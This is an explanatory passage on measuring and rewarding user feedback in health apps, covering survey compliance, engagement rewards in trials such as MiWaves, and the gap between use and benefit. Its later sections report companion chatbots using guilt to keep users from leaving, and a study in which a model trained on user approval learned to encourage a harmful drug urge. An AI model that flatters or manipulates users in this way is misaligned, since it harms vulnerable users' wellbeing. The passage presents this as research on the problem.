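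Comparisons across studies are mixed on whether more prompts lower compliance. *Ecological momentary assessment* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2022) pooled 477 articles and found that payment raised compliance but the number of prompts a day made no difference, according to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) covered 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more prompts in total and more days. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found that average compliance among studies of teenagers and young adults was 91% with one survey a day and 77% with several. At least 13 of its 48 studies had dropped participants from their analyses, which makes compliance look higher than it was. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the experiments,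 because researchers who ask more of people tend to pay them more.

### Single-tap questions on a watch

Asking smaller questions may work better than asking fewer. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* (Ponnada, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same year-long project as Prochnow and colleagues. On most days, a smartwatch vibrated four times an hour, or about 62 times a day, and showed one question each time, such as "Feeling stressed now?" The wearer had 20 seconds to tap "Yes", "Sort of" or "No". On the other days, the phone sent hourly surveys of 18 to 23 questions.

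The 177 participants in the analysis answered 80% of the watch questions that reached them and 71% of the phone surveys. The researchers paid for completed phone surveys, but the only reward for watch answers was keeping the watch. The difference in response was largest among people the team eventually removed for ignoring the phone surveys, whose odds of answering were 2.25 times as high on the watch. Participants also found the watch less of a burden, although it interrupted them about four times as often. At six months, those who later finished the study rated the watch 39 and the phone 44 on a burden scale from 19 to 95.

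The advantage disappears if prompts that arrived while a device was off or silenced are counted as unanswered. People then answered about 63% on the watch and 64% on the phone. The analysis also left out anyone who took part for less than six months, but it still suggests that the stress app would do better to ask one question after an exercise than ten in the evening.

### Replies, reminders and payment

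The StayWell text-message programme varied what it sent people, both when they answered its daily mood question and when they didn't. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,121 adults. If someone hadn't replied within two hours, the software had a 50% chance of sending a reminder: "Please don't forget to send in your mood rating". This design could show how many extra ratings a reminder brings in, but the paper does not report that.

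In one study, the software could reply to a mood rating with a general message suited to a low, middling or high mood. Some participants got a reply after 33% of their ratings, some after 66% and some every time. Those who got the fewest replies answered 80% of the mood questions, and those who got a reply every time answered 76%. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that automatic encouragement keeps people answering. Participants in the experiment with five kinds of message wanted a response to what they had written, which a stock phrase doesn't provide.

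People may also answer less often when they receive other messages. Those who received only mood questions answered 81% of them, compared with 74% to 76% for those who also received coping tips.

Paying participants raises response rates, but it can have side effects. m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a summary by a survey-software team, reports about 7% higher compliance in studies that paid participants. The amount paid seemed to matter less. Businelle and colleagues paid half their participants $1 per survey and the other half according to the percentage of surveys they completed, with nothing for those who completed less than 50%. Both groups completed about 83% to 84% of surveys, but those paid by percentage were more likely to find the app annoying and checked their earnings 77 times on average, compared with 56 for those paid per survey.

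*Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023) found that unannounced bonuses did not raise survey compliance among 196 students. Compliance fell from 89% to 70%, and students completed fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card.

Another option is to turn the questions into a game. Ponnada and colleagues review one study that found this raised response rates but encouraged careless answers, and another that found it increased engagement without lowering quality. Showing people charts of their own answers has also improved compliance, though the novelty may wear off.

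### When a question is worth asking

An answer is useful to the app only if it could change a later choice. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. For a yes-or-no question about one exercise, an app can calculate

value of asking = *q* × *N* × (expected best mean after the answer − best mean now) − *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the user answers, *N* is the number of choices still to come, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

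Suppose a user's mean for breathing is 0.70, while the walk has had a single yes, giving it Beta(2,1) and a mean of 0.67. The user has just finished a second walk. There is a two-in-three chance they would say it helped, which would raise the walk's mean to 0.75 and put it ahead of breathing. Otherwise the walk's mean would drop to 0.50 and breathing would stay ahead at 0.70. The expected best mean after an answer is therefore (2/3 × 0.75) + (1/3 × 0.70) = 0.733, a gain of 0.033. Over 30 more choices, that adds up to one extra helpful exercise. If the user answers only a quarter of the time, the expected gain from asking is a quarter of a helpful exercise, and the app should ask only if that outweighs the interruption.

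After a few more answers, the value of one more answer can fall to zero. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, breathing stood at Beta(7,3), with a mean of 0.70, and the walk at Beta(3,2), with a mean of 0.60. One more yes would raise the walk's mean only to 0.67, so no single answer about the walk could change which exercise has the higher mean. Two yeses in a row would raise it to 0.71, above breathing's. An app that considers one answer at a time would therefore stop asking too early. It should work out what the next few answers together could change.

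When a library is large, it makes more sense to ask about a type of exercise, such as breathing or movement, than about each exercise. The RELAX app for work stress chose from 179 short exercises, and users' ratings changed how likely it was to offer each one. Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested it with 46 employees in *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*. For three weeks, one group's app learned from each user's own ratings and the other's from everyone's combined ratings, and the two groups' stress did not differ. Someone who rated three exercises a day in that time would give 63 ratings, enough to cover about a third of the library once.

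The formula leaves out two effects of asking. If the app pools its data, one user's answer can improve choices for others, which makes asking new users more valuable. Answering can also affect the user, since 85% of participants in Businelle and colleagues' study said the questions made them more aware of their thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

### Free-text answers

A numerical rating doesn't include the reason for it. If someone rates a walk 2 out of 5 because of a twisted ankle, the app will wrongly infer that the person dislikes walking. If the app also asked for a short written explanation, a language model could use it to prevent this mistake.

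*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) tested a version of this idea in simulation. Each morning, a simulated participant describes how they are in a sentence such as "I twisted my ankle" or "I'm feeling positive". A Thompson sampling bandit, which uses only a few basic variables, proposes a message to encourage walking. A language model then reads the description, some background on the programme and a few guiding questions, and decides whether the app sends that message or nothing. When the simulation included periods in which participants could not walk, this method outperformed the bandit alone.

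Another language model wrote the participants' descriptions, and real ones would be vaguer ("bit rough today, might be ok later"). The design may also make messages look more effective than they are. When the language model blocks a message, the bandit records that the app sent nothing, along with the low step count that follows, so bad days count against sending nothing. It would be safer to leave those days out of the update, or to include in the bandit's context that the participant can't walk.

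For the stress app, a cautious approach would be to keep the numerical answer as the reward and use text only to explain it, such as by noting that someone interrupted the exercise. The app could show how it interpreted the text ("No walks until your ankle is better?") and let the user correct it.

Anyone who invites free text must also be ready for messages about suicide or self-harm. StayWell searched replies for words such as "kill" and "die" and raised 20 alerts. Nineteen were false alarms, set off by words such as "skills" and "San Diego". The other came from a participant who had written about dying. The lead researcher checked that they were safe and sent them crisis-line numbers. A language model would probably raise fewer false alarms, but a person still has to be available to respond.

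### Leading questions and explanations

"How much did that help?" assumes that the exercise helped, whereas "Did that help, make no difference or make things worse?" treats all three answers equally. A large green thumbs up beside a small grey thumbs down also pushes people towards praise, as does a message such as "Our team worked hard on this!" Even if this pressure doesn't change how the exercises rank, the app will overestimate how much they help and may offer one when it should leave the user alone. Threatening to end a user's 12-day streak if they skip the question may produce more answers, but some will come from people tapping anything to dismiss the prompt.

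Users should know what their answers change, because this is fair to them and can make the answers more useful. In Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment, people gave more feedback when they believed it counted for more. But people who know how a system works can also steer it. That is welcome when the question is whether they want more walks, but if they learn that reporting high stress brings more notifications, they may start to report less stress than they feel. An app can reduce that temptation by letting users set the number of notifications directly.

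### A prompt sequence for the stress app

The sequence below applies this evidence to the stress app. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| With each offer | "Would you like to do two minutes of slow breathing?" | Yes / Not now / No, thanks |
| As the exercise ends, at most once a day | "On afternoons like this, should we suggest breathing more often, less often or about the same?" | More / Same / Less / Skip |
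| At 8 pm on three random days a week | "How stressed do you feel right now?" | 0 to 10 / Skip |
| Sunday evening | "Is there anything we should take into account next week?" | Optional text |

The app counts "Not now" as evidence against the timing and "No, thanks" as evidence against the exercise. It asks the second question only when the answer could change what it offers. It asks for a preference instead of an estimate of benefit, and tells the user what the answer will change. A tap on "Skip" shows that the user saw the question, so the app can distinguish a refusal to answer from a question the user never saw.

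The evening question doesn't mention the exercise, so users have no reason to be kind about it. The app picks the days in advance and asks the question even if the user did no exercise that afternoon, because it needs those evenings for comparison. One person would take more than a year to give enough answers to distinguish the effects of reframing and breathing. A hundred users who each answered half of their questions would supply 150 reports a week, so the app could learn the average difference within a few weeks and then adjust it for each person.

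Beside the Sunday text box, the app displays a number to call in an emergency and a notice that software reads the answers. The app's reply mentions what the user wrote and the change it will make. The app shows each user at most 11 questions a week, not counting requests to respond to offers, and shows fewer to someone who ignores several in a row.

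## Engagement as the reward

Engagement signals take no extra effort from users, whereas many would skip most of even the short prompt sequence at the end of the last section. The phone logs each time someone opens the app or finishes a check-in, so a learning algorithm can get a reward at every decision point. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward was based on whether users opened the app within 30 minutes of reaching a shop. Gonzalez and colleagues report that this reward was always available, although some of the context was missing. Learning from use therefore avoids the bias caused by users who gave no feedback, which made exercise A look better than exercise B.

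Health researchers also care about use because an app can't help people who never open it. James, Krein and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, cite an estimate that about 71% of app users stop within about 90 days. Suppose the reframing exercise lowers stress by 0.9 points for people who do it. If 29% of users are still doing it after three months, the average benefit across everyone who installed the app is about 0.26 points. Keeping another 29% of users would double that average, which few improvements to the exercise itself could do.

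Engagement also supplies data. In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the algorithm for MiWaves, the cannabis app mentioned earlier. They say they reward engagement because researchers need it to judge afterwards whether the intervention worked. If a participant stops answering questions about cannabis, the researchers have no further answers to analyse.

People have to use a health app to benefit from it. Using engagement as the reward requires a stronger assumption, that whatever increases use also increases benefit. The algorithm learns which messages get people to use the app, but the reward doesn't measure whether the extra use improves their health.

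### MiWaves

MiWaves aims to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. Its pilot trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants across the United States, each for 30 days. Twice a day, the app asked for a check-in on cannabis use, sleep and other habits. Once the participant finished the check-in or ran out of time, the algorithm decided whether to send a message, such as an idea for managing stress or for spending time without cannabis, giving 60 decision points per person. The app drew the message at random from a pool, so the algorithm could learn when to send a message but not which one.

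Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define the reward as a score from 0 to 3. The last column of this table gives an invented example of an evening that would earn each score.

| Reward | What the app recorded | A possible evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No use of the app and no check-in | Went out with friends, smoked nothing, forgot about the phone |
| 1 | More than 10 seconds of browsing, but no check-in | Smoked, then looked at last week's chart |
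| 2 | A check-in, with "no" to the question about ideas | Smoked as usual and reported it |
| 3 | A check-in, with "yes" to the question about ideas | Considered a suggestion, then smoked as usual |

The question about ideas asked whether the participant had thought about or used any suggestion from the app's messages. Cannabis use does not affect the score. The person who went out with friends had the healthiest evening but earned the lowest reward, so the algorithm would count whatever it did beforehand as a failure. *reBandit* also records anyone who skips a check-in as having used cannabis. This was a sensible guess on average, because the team expected participants to be regular users, but it would be wrong for this person.

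The context included recent cannabis use, time of day and recent engagement, so the algorithm could learn, for example, that people are more likely to complete the next check-in if they get a message after smoking. It could not learn that a message makes people less likely to smoke, because smoking less earned no reward. Ghosh and colleagues explicitly assumed that higher engagement "will lead to lower cannabis use".

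The algorithm models the reward for participant *i* at decision point *t* as

*R*ᵢₜ = *g*(*S*ᵢₜ)ᵀ*α*ᵢ + *a*ᵢₜ *f*(*S*ᵢₜ)ᵀ*β*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ,

where *a*ᵢₜ is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the score the algorithm expects without a message, the second is the change it expects from sending one, and *ε*ᵢₜ is noise. The context *S*ᵢₜ consists of three yes-or-no facts, which can combine in eight ways, and the functions *g* and *f* give each combination its own estimate. Suppose the algorithm expects a score of 1.2 without a message and 1.5 with one on evenings when someone has recently smoked and has hardly used the app. It will lean towards sending a message. If it expects 2.4 without a message and 2.3 with one on mornings when a keen user has not smoked, it will lean towards staying silent.

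The weights *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ are each a group average plus the participant's deviation from it, as in the mixed-effects model described earlier. The algorithm updated them every night at 4 am. Once a week it also re-estimated how much participants differ from one another, which determines how much it relies on one person's data relative to the group's. MiWaves replaced ordinary Thompson sampling with a smoother rule, in which small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the probability of sending a message. This makes the data from a pooled algorithm easier to analyse after the trial.

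The scores are also unevenly spaced. Getting ten more people to complete a check-in instead of ignoring the app earns 20 points, while getting ten people who already check in to consider an idea earns only 10. The algorithm therefore gives a completed check-in twice the weight of a suggestion that someone takes up, although the suggestion is closer to what might reduce cannabis use. The top score also favours sending messages almost by definition, since a participant who has received no messages has no ideas to consider.

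#### What the pilot found

*It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 77% engagement rate with the check-ins. Of the 112 people who completed the final survey, 102 said that two check-ins a day were doable, and 82 reported no messages at inconvenient moments. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the effort of reading a message at 3.8, typing a reply at 4.7 and exploring a link at 5.2. An algorithm that counted clicks on links as engagement would have learned to send the messages that took people the most effort.

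In the open comments, 34 participants wrote, without being asked about it, that the app had made them more aware of their behaviour. One said the check-ins "forced me to confront how much weed I was smoking" and had prompted them to cut down. If recording a habit helps people change it, a completed check-in is part of the treatment, and rewarding it makes more sense than the table above suggests. But other participants found the messages condescending or said they caused guilt, which does not necessarily lead people to smoke less.

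The paper does not report whether cannabis use fell. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration, the main outcomes were the share of participants who downloaded the app and the share who rated it positively. The trial also had no comparison group. Participants were using cannabis at least three times a week when they joined and had some motivation to change, so some would probably have cut down anyway.

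The trial's data could still test part of the assumption. The algorithm randomised each message with a known probability, so researchers could use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate whether sending a message changed the cannabis use reported at the next check-in. If messages raised engagement but left cannabis use unchanged, that would count against using engagement as the reward. The main obstacle is that people who skipped the next check-in didn't report their use, and they may have used the most cannabis.

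### LowSalt4Life 2

The LowSalt4Life 2 team ruled out questionnaires and laboratory tests and chose app opens within a 30-minute window as its reward. The window was a compromise between catching slow responses and excluding unrelated ones, much like the step-count window in HeartSteps. Opening the app seemed a reasonable sign of progress in the early months because most participants did not yet routinely choose low-salt food.

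Gonzalez and colleagues accept that app use "will no longer be a good proxy" for participants who had changed their habits by the final month and no longer needed the app. Reminders might still help these people keep up the habit, but the algorithm might send too few because reminders would no longer lead to app use. The team accepted this because people tire of notifications, so sending fewer had some advantages.

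Success and failure can look the same in app-use data. Suppose a notification raises a participant's chance of opening the app from 20% to 50% in the first month, but only from 8% to 10% by the sixth. The participant may have learned which foods to buy, or may have given up on the diet. Sending fewer notifications suits the first case, but the second calls for a different kind of help. App use doesn't show which has happened, but a urine test or a few questions about food might.

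ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LowSalt4Life* lists the trial as completed, with 410 participants, but gives no results. The main comparison won't show whether learning from app use improves health. Half the participants had the app alone, and half also received notifications when they reached a shop or restaurant. For the first two months, the software sent these notifications at random 80% of the time, without learning. Half of the notification group, about 100 people, then switched to the learning algorithm. According to the registration, the main and secondary outcomes come from the first two months, so any evidence of the algorithm's effect on health will come from exploratory measures in the next four.

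The team compared its algorithm with a simpler one and a more complicated one in simulations. Its algorithm performed acceptably whether or not the effect of notifications depended on context, while a single simulation of the most complicated algorithm took more than 14 days. The team scored each algorithm by how often simulated users opened the app, so the simulations support the choice of algorithm given that reward but don't test whether the reward was a good one.

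Evidence on the app is mixed. *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)* reports an eight-week pilot that compared an earlier version of the app with no app. Sodium intake fell more in the app group according to a food questionnaire and an estimate from single urine samples. The groups did not differ significantly in sodium measured from 24-hour urine collections, in what people recalled eating, or in blood pressure. The 24-hour collection is usually the most trusted of these measures, so it is unclear whether the earlier version reduced salt intake at all, and even less clear whether using it more would reduce intake further.

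*Effectiveness of a Sodium-Reduction Smartphone App and Reduced-Sodium Salt* (Eyles, Grey and colleagues, 2023), a study of another salt app, found that 75% of participants reported using the app they were given, but found no evidence that sodium intake fell. This doesn't show that using the app is worthless, because someone who scanned a few products on one shopping trip could truthfully report using it, and so little use might not change anyone's diet.

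### How use and benefit separate

The most hopeful reason for use to fall while the benefit continues is that the user has formed a habit and no longer needs the app. In the stress app, a user who has learned reframing well may do it in their head during a difficult meeting, without opening the app. An algorithm that learned which exercises keep people coming back could start to avoid those that teach lasting skills, because users who learn these skills leave sooner.

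Heavy use can also be a symptom. A user who worries about their health may open a stress app fifteen times a day to check their heart rate chart. Each look brings brief relief, then the worry returns and they look again. Measured by opens per day, the app is serving this user very well. If the algorithm is rewarded on that measure and can choose what appears on the home screen, it will learn to put the chart there, although a therapist would probably advise the user to look at it less.

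Reminders cause a different problem because they work immediately but can wear out. Suppose a user opens the app on 30% of days without a reminder, and that a reminder raises the chance that day by 15 percentage points. Each reminder also makes the user a little more weary of the app, and lowers the chance of opening it on every later day by one point. If the app sends a reminder every day, this is what happens over a month:

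| | No reminders | Daily reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the app on day 1 | 30% | 45% |
| Chance on day 16 | 30% | 30% |
| Chance on day 30 | 30% | 16% |
| Expected opens over the month | 9.0 | 9.15 |

Thirty reminders have gained almost nothing, and the user would now open the app on only 1% of days without one. A plain bandit would never detect this problem, because it credits each reminder only with what happens straight afterwards. On day 30, it can still correctly estimate that a reminder raises the chance of an open by 15 percentage points, from 1% to 16%, so it would keep sending them. Ghosh and colleagues recognised this risk in MiWaves and adjusted the reward to account for the later burden of each message, as a later section explains.

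People may also use an app because someone is paying them. A participant who earns money for each check-in could tap through the questions in ten seconds and say yes to the one about ideas, scoring a 3 in the MiWaves scheme every time. This person would score 3 with or without a message, so messages would appear to make no difference. In an algorithm that pools data across participants, enough people like this would hide a real effect on everyone else. An app trained on data from paid volunteers may also do badly once the payments stop. The smoking-message system described earlier lost most of its ratings when its payments ended.

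Some participants may not be real users. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes how the MiWaves staff discovered fraudulent participants on the first day of the trial and removed them. The learning algorithm's list of participants was not updated to match, and the algorithm gave one participant the decision it had made for another. The team fixed the fault within a day. The fraudulent accounts did little damage because staff caught them early, but an engagement signal alone cannot reveal such accounts, as a fake account can complete check-ins very reliably.

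### A model of inconsistent preferences

Usage can be misleading even without payment or fraud, when ordinary people freely choose to keep using something. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer an explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that a platform wants its users to be better off but can observe only their behaviour. In their model, each user has impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever is on the screen, and deliberate preferences, which take account of what else the user could do with the time. The user's welfare depends on the deliberate preferences, but either set can keep the user scrolling.

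In a simplified version of their model, a user opens an app and looks at one item after another. A worthwhile item has value *v*, and every item costs *c* in time that the user could spend elsewhere. After each worthwhile item, there is a chance *q* that the next is worthwhile too. Otherwise, the app has nothing more of value to offer in that session. At that point the deliberate side wants to stop, but after each item the impulsive side continues anyway with probability *p*. On average,

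items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

benefit to the user = (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *cp*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula counts the worthwhile items and the second counts the items that the user views on impulse. With *v* = 3 and *c* = 1, four versions of an app would compare as follows:

| Version | *q* | *p* | Worthwhile items | Impulsive items | Total viewed | Benefit to the user |
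|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Better content | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2 | 9 | 11 | −5 |

In the model, better content and a stronger pull on impulse both raise the number of items from 3 to 5, but better content more than doubles the user's benefit, while the stronger pull cuts it by two thirds. The two changes would look equally good in an experiment that measured only engagement, and an algorithm that controlled both would probably change whichever was easier. Engagement is still a useful guide when two versions differ only in the quality of their content, because the more engaging one is then also better for users.

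The last row shows why designers can't rely on dissatisfied users to leave gradually. The app gets nearly four times as much engagement as the original while making its users worse off. A user whose deliberate side notices this would do best to delete the app. Engagement would stay high, at 11 items a session, until the user did so, and then fall to none.

Health apps often face the opposite conflict, in which users want on reflection to do an exercise but feel an impulse to skip it. The HabitLab users who installed a tool to limit their browsing and then kept choosing no intervention showed a similar conflict. People rarely do a thought-reframing exercise on impulse and regret it, so compulsive use is a danger mainly for the parts of a health app that resemble social media, such as feeds, streaks, charts and chatbots. In the other parts, rewarding use is more likely to fill the app with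 pleasant, undemanding exercises.

### Engagement compared with what users say

Researchers have used users' own opinions to test systems that learn from engagement, though mostly in entertainment. In the earliest comparison covered here, *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to one of six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender learned to predict the star ratings users would give. Another learned to predict whether they would click on a film, add it to a wishlist or rate it 4 stars or more.

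| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further browsing pages per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Negative actions were low ratings and clicks on "not interested". All the differences in activity were statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not. The recommender trained on actions got people to do more of everything, including rejecting its suggestions. On the front page, the ratings recommender drew about 3.7 positive actions for each negative one, and the actions recommender drew about 2.8. Across all the recommenders, users who viewed more browsing pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were struggling to find something to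 watch. Page views alone would have made the actions recommender look far better.

The study doesn't prove that the two recommenders satisfied people equally. Only about 60 users of each recommender answered each survey question, too few to detect a modest difference. The actions recommender also learned partly from explicit feedback, since high ratings counted as positive actions.

Two of the other recommenders bear on health apps. One, a bandit that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions, kept most of the gain in front-page activity without significantly increasing browsing. The other used a user's return within a week as its reward, much as a wellbeing app might use a return the next day. It did not significantly increase returns, and users tended to find its suggestions less accurate and less appealing, though these differences were not statistically significant. Returning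 depends on so much besides the last set of recommendations that the signal may have been too noisy to learn from, and a stress app would face the same difficulty. The algorithms are old, however, and current ones might do better with the same reward.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for users in early 2023 with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but did not prefer the political posts it picked, so engagement was a poor guide to which political posts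 they wanted.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if the platform ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead. The feed would contain less anger and hostility, but it might also show people fewer views from the other political side. Asking people what they want avoids some of the problems with engagement but doesn't guarantee a good result, and ratings can be gamed, as the next section describes. Few health apps contain political arguments, but an average could hide a harmful category of content in them too. An app could be right about what most users want most of the time and still learn to send the few messages that provoke a strong reaction, such as those that made some MiWaves participants feel guilty.

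The evidence on mental health apps is weaker. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* (2022) compared 56 apps using expert quality scores, app store ratings, and estimates of how many people used each app and for how long. It measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two measures rank the apps identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Expert scores had a correlation of 0.39 with monthly active users. If there were no ties, the app that experts scored higher would have more active users in about 70% of pairs. But expert scores had almost no relation to the share of users still using an app 1, 7 or 30 days after downloading it. Their correlation with store ratings was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

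So expert opinion, popularity and retention, which a designer might use interchangeably, rank the same apps quite differently. An app can have many active users because it is good, or because its owner advertises heavily and replaces the people who leave. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it did not include symptoms, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three as a measure of benefit. It also compares whole apps, while an algorithm has to choose between messages within a single app, where the relationships could be different.

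### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Users who say goodbye are being unusually clear about what they want, so farewells are a good test of how a system behaves when it has a reason to prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, responded to 1,200 farewells. The apps that used emotional appeals to get users to stay did so in more than a third of cases, for instance by making the user feel guilty for leaving or by hinting at something the user would miss.

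The team then reproduced these replies in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The increase came mainly from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some angry participants wrote back to object. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

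An algorithm that learned from the number of messages would score an angry reply the same as a friendly one. It would therefore favour these farewells, at least until people began to leave, even if nobody had designed them to prolong conversations. The study does not establish how the commercial apps came to behave this way. Their companies might have rewarded longer conversations, or the chatbots might have copied the way clingy characters talk in fiction.

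These apps sell companionship, which most wellbeing apps do not, so the figure of 14 times should not be expected to apply to a reminder about breathing exercises. The risk is greatest when a health app includes a chatbot with a personality, especially for lonely users. Even these apps can avoid the tactics, as Flourish, a wellbeing app and one of the six in the audit, used none of them. But a milder version could appear in almost any app. If the stress app learned to end sessions with "You haven't seen what your chart says about Tuesdays", more users would stay for another minute, but few would be less stressed as a result.

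### Time in the app and work on the task

Researchers who reward engagement want people to do a particular activity, such as a meditation or a check-in, and the treatment works through that activity. They rarely want people to spend as long as possible in an app. Evidence about film sites and chatbots concerns time and attention, so it may have little bearing on a reward that counts completed exercises.

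*MindfulAgents* (2026) compared a system that uses language models to personalise meditations with a version that didn't personalise them. Participants followed a set course for two weeks and could then meditate as much as they liked for another two. The researchers measured engagement as the number of meditation sessions each person completed per day in that second period. The personalised group completed 425 sessions in total and the other group 279. Completing a session doesn't prove that someone meditated, but it is much closer to the purpose of the app than opening it.

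MiWaves and LowSalt4Life 2 fall at different points on this scale. In a MiWaves check-in, people record their cannabis use, which may itself help them cut down. Opening LowSalt4Life is only a step towards looking up a food. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that future designs might use an intermediate outcome closer to the target behaviour. For LowSalt4Life, this could be a search for a low-salt alternative, which the phone can record as easily as the opening of the app.

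An algorithm rewarded for completed exercises gains nothing by prolonging a session with charts and cliffhangers. But people can complete a meditation without paying attention, for example while cooking dinner, and those who have learned the skill may still stop using the recordings, which lowers the reward even though the app has helped them. The reward also continues to favour easy exercises over hard ones unless designers compare exercises of similar difficulty. A daily cap could limit some of the damage. If the stress app counted only one exercise a day, a user who did one and stopped would score as well as a user who did six.

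Doing more of a therapeutic task also does not always go with better health. CED Clinic's *Exploring Digital Cannabis Harm Reduction in First-Episode Psychosis* summarises a trial that assigned 46 people with a recent first episode of psychosis an app with six lessons on reducing the harm from cannabis. Those who completed more lessons did not have significantly better outcomes. People with more education and more social support were more likely to complete most of the lessons, which makes it hard to interpret any comparison between those who completed more and those who completed fewer. The trial was also small enough that the analysis could have missed a worthwhile effect of the lessons.

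A correlation between doing more breathing exercises and feeling less stressed would not show that the exercises help, since calm people might find it easier to do them. The algorithm's designers need to know whether the extra exercises it prompts are useful, and they can find out by randomising the prompts. If a prompt raises the average number of exercises from 0.4 to 0.6 a day, and each exercise lowers evening stress by 0.5 points, then stress should be 0.1 points lower on days with a prompt. If the reduction is smaller, the extra exercises were less useful than the ones people would have done anyway, perhaps because users hurried through them to clear the notification.

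That test would need about 12,500 evening reports, half of them from days with a prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference in evening stress, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. A thousand users answering three times a week could supply these in a little over four weeks, but a pilot study with 100 users would take most of a year. Larger trials can compare whole systems instead, as researchers did with IntelliCare, a set of mental health apps. Its recommendations increased use but did not clearly improve symptoms.

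## When a system learns to win approval

Learning from helpfulness ratings instead of app use removes the reward for cliffhangers, but it rewards pleasing the person rating. How much harm this can do depends on what the algorithm controls. The stress app's bandit only chooses which of three exercises to offer, and psychologists have vetted all three. At worst, it learns to offer the most-liked one every afternoon, which helps users less than it could but does not hurt them.

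Suppose a language model writes the app's replies, and the developers train it on thumbs up and thumbs down. A user says their manager criticised them in front of everyone and they plan to skip tomorrow's meeting. The model could suggest the reframing exercise or ask what the manager said. It could also write, "You deserve better, and a day away from them is self-care." Nobody has vetted that reply, but it might well earn the most approval, and training would then make similar replies more common. Sycophancy is unjustified agreement or praise that a model gives because its training rewards approval.

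A simple model shows when training on approval does harm. Suppose each possible reply contains some help *H* and some flattery *F*, and the user's approval is *A* = *H* + *F*. If developers select replies for high approval, the average change in help for each extra point of approval is

Cov(*H*, *A*)/Var(*A*) = (*σ*ₕ² + *ρσ*ₕ*σ*𝒻)/(*σ*ₕ² + *σ*𝒻² + 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*𝒻),

where *σ*ₕ and *σ*𝒻 measure how much help and flattery vary between replies, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Take *σ*ₕ = 1 and *σ*𝒻 = 2. If help and flattery are unrelated, a fifth of every gain in approval is extra help, so training on approval is inefficient but still useful. If *ρ* is −0.7, each extra point of approval costs 0.18 points of help. The effect turns harmful when *ρ* falls below −*σ*ₕ/*σ*𝒻, which is −0.5 here.

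When a system chooses from a fixed menu of exercises, its flattery can't vary much. A language model can flatter as much as the user will reward, which raises *σ*𝒻, so a weaker conflict between help and flattery is enough to cause harm. The conflict also depends on the topic. When someone asks for a breathing exercise, the pleasing reply is usually useful, but it may not be when they want support for skipping a meeting.

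### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a model behaves when it is trained to win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly in their tests. The model replied to a user simulated by another language model, which then rated the reply. The team trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the cycle several times. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas the usual method needs comparisons between two replies to the same message.

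They built four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouragement | Encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
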